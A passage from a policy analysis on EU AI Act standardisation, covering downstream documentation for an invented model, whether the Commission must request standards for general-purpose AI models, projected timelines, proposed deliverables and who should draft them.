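Model providers have good reasons to withhold some information. A successful mixture of training data may have taken years of experiments to find, and a competitor could buy a subscription and ask for the same documents that Quill does. EU law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, which is difficult once the owner has sent it to thousands of customers. Detailed lists of data sources may also help copyright owners sue.

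Detailed documentation can also create security risks. Someone who knows exactly how a developer filters its data can plan how to get harmful material past the filter. A list of unresolved failures can help people attack every product built on the model. Sharing such details with the AI Office, under confidentiality rules, carries less risk than sharing them with every customer.

These objections are strong for training recipes, detailed filtering rules and weaknesses that attackers could exploit, but much weaker for ordinary test results. Quill could discover for itself that Larch reads Dutch applications less reliably than English ones, so telling Quill reveals no secret about how the developer trained the model. Advance notice of an update doesn't reveal such secrets either.

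### Closing the gap

A standard documentation format would be the quickest improvement. The steel industry has one in EN 10204, which defines the inspection documents that suppliers send to buyers. A "3.1" certificate gives the buyer test results for the delivered goods, such as the steel's strength, without revealing how the mill made it. An inspector who is independent of the manufacturing department confirms the results.

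A similar certificate for Larch could identify the exact version and give results by language, with the test conditions and confidence intervals. It could also list known failures that are safe to disclose and describe the tests for bias. Its value would depend on the quality of the underlying tests. The Model Documentation Form is a natural starting point, but it focuses on how a provider built the model, while Quill mostly needs to know how the model performs.

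Contract clauses can deal with changes to a model over time. Quill, for instance, needs 90 days' notice of updates and access to the old version for a year. A large employer could probably negotiate these terms, but a company of 40 people usually has to accept the supplier's standard contract. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed protecting small companies from unfair terms of this kind, but the final Act left this out. The AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms for suppliers of high-risk systems, which Quill could at least cite in negotiations.

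Model-level standards could save the most work. If 500 companies each spend €40,000 testing the same general properties of Larch, they spend €20 million in total. Larch's developer could instead run the tests once, using an agreed method, and the standards for high-risk systems could specify when companies can rely on the results. Someone would still have to test the finished tool, because a model that summarises reports fairly may score job applicants unfairly. Compliance with a model standard would not automatically give Quill a presumption of conformity, because Quill's duties come from different articles of the Act.

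The certificate should come first, with notice of updates as a compulsory field so that small customers do not have to bargain for it. JTC 21 could refer to the certificate in the supplier clause of the next edition of EN 18286, and model-level test methods could follow as they mature. These steps would not settle whether Article 10 covers Larch's original training data, so the Commission should issue guidance on that before December 2027. Preferably, the guidance would accept thorough tests of the finished tool where a company cannot obtain the data. Without guidance, Quill could follow every available standard and still not know whether it may sell its software.

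## Will the Commission request standards for these models, and what would it ask for?

As of early December 2026, the European Commission had announced no request for standards on general-purpose AI models and no date for one.

### Testing the Code first

Bertuzzi (November 2025) reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission would use the Code as a testing ground and begin work on standards only after getting feedback from its use. Companies might then have no legal certainty until at least 2030, by which time new technology or changes to the law could have made the planned standards less relevant.

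The Commission's plans for 2026 fit this policy. According to LexisNexis, the Commission's list of priorities for the AI Act began with the procedural rules for enforcing the GPAI duties, which it adopted in the summer. MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* also lists regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new systems under supervision, and the AI Office's role in market surveillance.

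AI comes first among the five priorities in the Union work programme for 2026, the Commission's plan of 43 actions on European standards. When CEN and CENELEC welcomed the programme, they described JTC 21's general work on safe and transparent AI but did not mention general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Rolling Plan for ICT standardisation* (2025), a broader working document with about 260 actions, predicted in its introduction that more standardisation requests would follow the one for AI. The introduction named several digital laws that might need them, such as the Data Act and the Digital Services Act, but did not mention the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

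Meanwhile, the Commission is still putting effort into the Code. Its October 2026 report on Commitment 8 interprets the Code's wording much as a court would interpret a statute, looking at the ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and the purpose. The Commission probably would not have published such a detailed analysis if it expected to replace the text soon.

### Does the Act require a request?

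Article 40(2), in the amended text on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to issue standardisation requests "without undue delay". These must cover all the requirements for high-risk systems and, "as applicable", the duties of providers of general-purpose AI models.

The Commission has no duty to request standards for models if "as applicable" means "if the Commission sees fit". But in the first paragraph of the same article, the phrase doesn't give anyone a choice. That paragraph says that following a standard gives a presumption of conformity with the high-risk requirements or, "as applicable", with the model duties, depending on which set the product has to meet. Legislators could write "as appropriate" when they wanted to leave room for judgement, as they did for reporting incidents to national authorities. "As applicable" might also mean "once the duties apply", but the model duties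 have applied since August 2025.

The Commission therefore probably has to make a request at some point. It has more freedom over what the request covers, because the Act calls for requests on "all requirements" for high-risk systems but only on "obligations" for models. A request about incident reporting alone might be enough, at least at first.

The Commission also has some freedom over timing, since a delay is "undue" only if there is no good reason for it. It has a fairly good reason to wait, because legislators created codes of practice to cover the period before standards exist, and it makes sense to learn from the first one. But the Act has been in force for 28 months, and the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems more than a year before legislators adopted the Act. Waiting will be harder to justify once the AI Office has enforced the duties for two or three years,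 and a first request in 2030 would be very difficult to defend.

Few parties could force the Commission to act sooner. Under the EU treaties, a member state or another EU institution can sue the Commission for failing to act, after first calling on it to act and giving it two months to respond. An AI company probably could not, because the Commission would address the request to standards bodies. Sweden won such a case in 2015, after the Commission missed a fixed date for setting criteria for chemicals that disrupt hormones. A requirement to act "without undue delay" would be much harder for a court to enforce than a fixed date.

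Legislators amended Article 40 in the AI Omnibus. They told the Commission to request, again without undue delay, standards that help companies comply with the high-risk rules and EU product laws at the same time, for example when they make medical devices. They added nothing on GPAI models, perhaps because they were content to wait or thought the existing sentence was clear enough. The standards bodies now have this extra work to do, and it may well come before any work on models.

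### The missing work on energy

Another, firmer instruction in Article 40(2) is that the standardisation request "shall also ask for" deliverables on the energy-efficient development of GPAI models and on reducing the resources that high-risk systems consume. A deliverable is anything a standards body produces under a request, such as a technical report or a full standard.

The European Commission's current request for high-risk systems, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten areas of work, none of them on energy, and mentions environmental protection only in general terms. The Commission could argue that energy-efficient models belong in a later request on models, but that would not explain why it left out the energy consumption of high-risk systems.

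The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, announced in October that she had closed a related inquiry into general-purpose models and energy consumption (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). She encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's aims but cannot compel it to do so.

A standard would help even with basic figures such as the energy used for training. Providers must already record this, but the result depends on what they count. Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. On chips that each perform 5 × 10^14 operations a second and draw 700 watts, this takes about 28 million chip-hours and 19 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If the rest of the servers and the cooling use as much again, the total is 39 gigawatt-hours. Larch's developer could report either figure, and a customer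 comparing Larch with another model would not know which one the developer had used. A measurement standard could specify what to count, without the uncertainty that surrounds tests for dangerous capabilities.

### From a draft request to the Official Journal

Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, sets out the procedure for requesting standards. The Commission normally announces planned requests in the annual work programme, as it did in the 2024 programme before it replaced the first AI request. The 2027 programme is therefore the first place to look for a change of policy.

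The Commission then drafts the request and consults the standards bodies, stakeholder organisations and the AI Board. Article 40(2) also requires it to consult the Act's advisory forum, which represents companies and civil society. The forum did not exist when the Commission wrote the 2025 request. Uuk reports that the forum held its second meeting in November 2026 and elected two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial views. A committee of national officials votes on the draft before the Commission adopts it.

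Each standards body has one month to accept or refuse the request. If it accepts, it has to plan the work in detail and report regularly. The 2025 request gave CEN and CENELEC two months to update their plans and requires them to report on progress every three months.

Commission officials can comment on draft standards but cannot vote on them. The Commission told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials had registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office's unit for regulation and compliance. They explain the law and point out problems that would prevent the Commission from citing a standard. The Commission believes it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements.

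For some laws, the Commission hires private consultants to check whether standards are suitable, but it decided to assess the AI Act standards itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the existing drafts, partly as practice for the final assessments. If the Commission requested standards for models, the AI Office, which has 140 staff, would have to attend the meetings and judge the results while also running the Code and enforcing the Act. That workload gives the office a practical reason to wait, in addition to the legal one.

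The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard even after it has been cited in the Official Journal. The Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### If the request came in 2027

The high-risk standards give a rough idea of how long these steps take. The first AI request dates from 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission circulated its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) on 14 January 2025 and adopted the final version on 23 June. The scenario below applies the same intervals to a request for model standards, starting with a draft in April 2027.

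| Step | High-risk standards | Scenario for models |
|---|---|---|
| Commission circulates a draft request | 14 January 2025, for the replacement | April 2027 |
| Commission adopts the request | Five months later | September 2027 |
| Standards bodies accept | One month allowed | October 2027 |
| First standard comes out | July 2026, 38 months after the first request | November 2030 |
| Commission cites the standard | October 2026, three months later | February 2031 |

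The estimate of the drafting time could be too optimistic, because EN 18286 was the first of the high-risk standards to be ready. Most of the others are still unfinished more than 42 months after the request. EN 18286 is also about quality management, where committees have decades of experience, while a standard on testing frontier models would have few precedents. But JTC 21 now knows how to write standards for the AI Act, and it would have the Code as a starting text.

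A narrow standard could be much quicker. If the Commission requested a common format for incident reports in September 2027, a committee wrote it in 18 months and the Commission cited it three months later, companies could use it from June 2029. The Commission estimates that European standards take six years on average. At that pace, a request in September 2027 would lead to a standard in September 2033.

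On these figures, 2030 now looks optimistic for any complicated standard. The first review of the Code is due by mid-2027. If the Commission waits for the results before drafting a request, the dates in the table could slip by another year.

Under the wait-and-see policy, work on standards would begin only after the Code had been tested, but the two could overlap. A committee that started in 2027 could use feedback from 2028 and 2029 while it was still drafting. If the Commission starts early, it risks asking for the wrong things, but it can amend a request, as it did in 2025. Starting late is worse, because lessons from the Code will not shorten the consultations, the enquiry and the vote by much.

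The 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027, and much of the work is still to do, so the Commission will presumably extend or replace it. That would be a convenient time to add some duties for general-purpose models, or at least the missing work on energy.

### How the proposed reform would change the timetable

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission expects its measures to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. That would help with difficult subjects, but EN 18286 took less than four years even under the old rules.

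Another measure, which would matter more for AI models, could let standards bodies publish interim deliverables that support conformity while they finish the full standard. In the scenario, a committee might issue rules for reporting test results in 2029 and leave the harder rules on running the tests until 2031. Companies would need to know whether an interim document gives them a full presumption of conformity or only useful evidence of conformity. If it gives the presumption, the Commission should check it as carefully as a finished standard.

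The proposal would also let more organisations write standards. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that other standards organisations could contribute where needs are urgent or highly specialised, and frontier models fit that description well. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026) says the Commission could send requests to designated organisations beyond CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Many important IT standards already come from such organisations.

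In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open source and open standards. Adach considers the current system poorly suited to fast-moving technologies, especially software.

The reform may arrive too late for a request in 2027. The Parliament and the Council have only begun to examine it, and they took about 17 months to adopt the current regulation. At the same pace, they would finish in March 2028, so the Commission would have to start under the old rules. It could write the request in separate parts so it can move some to the new procedures later.

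### What a request could contain

A request for models could follow the format of the 2025 request, which has a short legal part and two annexes. The first annex lists the ten areas of work in a line or two each, and the second sets out what the standards must achieve. This sketch covers evaluation, mitigation and incident reporting, plus the energy work that Article 40(2) requires.

| Deliverable | Type | Models covered | Due after the request | Revision |
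|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of serious incidents | Process, with a common data format | Models with systemic risk | 18 months | Every two years |
| Running and reporting of model evaluations | Process and measurement | Models with systemic risk | 24 months | Every year |
| Mitigation of systemic risks and testing of safeguards | Process, with some measurement | Models with systemic risk | 30 months | Every two years |
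| Energy used in developing a model | Measurement | All GPAI models | 24 months | Every three years |

The request should define the models by referring to Article 51, which sets the rules on systemic risk, rather than repeating the 10^25 threshold. The Commission is reviewing that figure and would otherwise have to amend the request whenever the figure changed.

Models with published weights need separate clauses. After an incident, a developer can search the logs from its own servers, but it has no logs from people who downloaded the model. The standard on incidents could require developers who publish weights to provide a public contact point and keep a fingerprint of each released version, so that investigators can at least identify the model they have found.

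For evaluations, the committee would write rules on how to run and report a test. Under the 2025 request, any reference in a standard to another document must be clear and specific, and a clause that only refers to another standard cannot count as covering the legal requirements addressed there. If the same rules applied, a list of approved tests that changes every few months would have to stay outside the harmonised standard, as guidance from the AI Office. A company would get the presumption of conformity for running its tests properly, but would still have to justify its choice of tests.

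The deliverable on mitigation could specify how to test a safeguard. A standard could state what skills the specialists who attack the safeguard need, require them to adapt their methods when an attack fails, and require a new test whenever the developer changes the safeguard. Larch's developer would report its 97 per cent success rate with a margin of error, but the committee would not decide whether that rate was high enough.

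The request should make that limit explicit. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends that EU law rule out standards that define ethical values or fundamental rights. Standards should not define acceptable risk either. Without an explicit limit, a committee might do so indirectly, by choosing a pass mark that the participating companies already meet.

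The committee would have to rewrite much of the Code's text. The 2025 request calls for "objectively verifiable criteria", where applicable, and practical methods to check compliance. The Code's clause requiring an "appropriate" safety margin, for example, provides neither. The committee would also have to reconcile the Code's demanding idea of the state of the art with the more settled one in the 2025 request. It could do this by making the standard a set of minimum methods and requiring companies to add a newer method once the AI Office has published evidence that it works better.

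Frequent revision would also cause delays, because the Commission would have to assess and cite each new edition before companies could claim the presumption of conformity for it. If this took three months, as with EN 18286, companies could not claim the presumption for an annual edition during the first quarter of its life. The Commission could shorten the delay by assessing only the changes. The request should also remain valid until at least 2035. The 2025 request expires only 18 months after its delivery date, and a similar limit here would leave no time for several rounds of revision.

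### Who would write the standards?

JTC 21 is the obvious candidate to write these standards. It already works on the Act, knows the Commission's requirements and could make the new standards consistent with those for high-risk systems. But it has worked mainly on quality management, data and other matters that concern finished products. It would need to recruit people who test frontier models, and many of them work for the companies the standards would apply to.

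ETSI is strongest in security. The Commission sent its 2025 request only to CEN and CENELEC but told them to take ETSI's work into account, especially on cybersecurity and on testing and validation. Companies, including American ones, can join ETSI directly, whereas they take part in JTC 21 through national standards bodies. Direct membership used to give large companies more formal power in ETSI. Since a 2022 amendment to Regulation 1025/2012, only national standards bodies may take the main decisions on standards the Commission has requested, such as accepting the request and adopting the final text. Companies can still write much of the text, which may matter more than the final vote.

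The third option is to adopt texts from ISO and IEC. Their joint AI committee has a broad membership and an American secretariat, and each participating country, including the US and China, has one vote. International standards would suit companies that sell the same model everywhere. The 2025 request allows CEN and CENELEC to build on them only if they are compatible with the Act's definitions, aims and obligations, a condition that ISO/IEC 42001 has already failed to meet.

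A copyright dispute is an even bigger obstacle. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in the disclosure of harmonised standards. ISO and IEC, which sell their standards, have sued the Commission. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief by Sweden's trade agency Kommerskollegium, reports that the Commission has received no harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC texts for citation since March 2024. The reform would create free repositories for standards developed under EU law, so it will probably not end the conflict. For now, a committee could borrow definitions and ideas from ISO and IEC but should write its own text.

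The reform could add a fourth group, such as the IEEE, a US-based engineering association that also writes standards. Its experts might be better qualified in some areas, but the companies would still have influence because they employ many of the people who know how to test these models.

Nobody outside JTC 21 can easily measure that influence. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. When it asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. According to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, the proposed regulation would require standards bodies to publish the participants in each project. The Commission could include this requirement in a standardisation request before the regulation applies.

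JTC 21 should lead the work on evaluation, mitigation and incidents, and ETSI should be responsible for any later standard on protecting model weights. The convenors should come from public institutes or universities, as most of the Code's chairs did, and the EU should pay for their time. Company experts would still contribute what they know about how models behave, but someone who doesn't work for a company that sells models would write the drafts.

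### What the parties want

The Commission wants evidence from the Code of Practice before it requests standards. A request would give standards bodies influence and new work, but CEN and CENELEC still have to finish most of the standards for high-risk AI systems. Some standards organisations also doubt that product safety methods suit general-purpose AI models.

Model providers have mixed interests in standards. A company that complains of legal uncertainty, as Meta does, should welcome a presumption of conformity, but it may prefer the freedom the Code gives it to choose its own tests and risk tiers. BusinessEurope (2026), which represents European industry broadly, wants faster standardisation that keeps consensus and technical excellence. Speed and consensus conflict when an important company keeps objecting, because the committee must either continue talking or overrule it.

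Small companies mainly want a say in how standards are drafted. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December by three of their associations, supports the aims of the reform but asks for stronger representation. Few small companies train models with systemic risk, but many build products on them, like Quill, the hiring software company from the previous section. These companies would benefit from standards that produce test results they can use.

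Civil society groups are concerned about who writes the rules. The Court of Justice held in James Elliott Construction, a 2016 case about building materials, that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the public should be able to see the minutes, the working documents and the interests of the people who draft the standards. The Commission replies that standardisation is a private activity based on consensus, which it monitors and checks at the end. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked for more transparency. This criticism is fair, but many of the same groups also want strict enforcement of the Act, which the AI Office will find hard if the rules are not written down.

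### Could the Code simply stay?

The Commission could keep revising the Code instead of requesting standards. Standards are most useful in markets such as toys, where there are thousands of manufacturers and laboratories and the regulator cannot talk to all of them. The systemic-risk tier has perhaps 5 to 15 companies, so the AI Office can meet with them all.

A code is also much faster to write than a standard, as the first code showed. Anyone can read the Code for free, and because following it gives no presumption of conformity, a weak passage does not bind the AI Office.

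Companies can refuse to sign a revised code or leave it, and if the Commission never requested standards, it would have little to fall back on. It could not impose common specifications either, because it can do so only after a request has failed. The AI Office would also continue to help write the Code, assess it and enforce the law behind it. The Act sets no expiry date for the Code, but Article 40(2) still calls for a request. If legislators want a permanent code, they should amend that article and remove the wording in Articles 53 and 55 that treats the Code as a stopgap.

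The Commission would do better to make a narrow request in 2027 and keep the Code for everything that changes too quickly for a standards committee to keep up with. Standards and the Code can coexist if a standard replaces the Code only for the duties it covers. The Commission should confirm this reading in the request, so that companies don't lose the Code's help with risk tiers just because there is a standard form for reporting incidents.

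The Commission will probably move more slowly than that, because it still has to finish reviewing the Code, prepare possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, and assess a backlog of standards for high-risk systems. A limited request in 2028 seems more likely than a full one in 2027. The first cited standard on evaluations would then come in 2031 or 2032.
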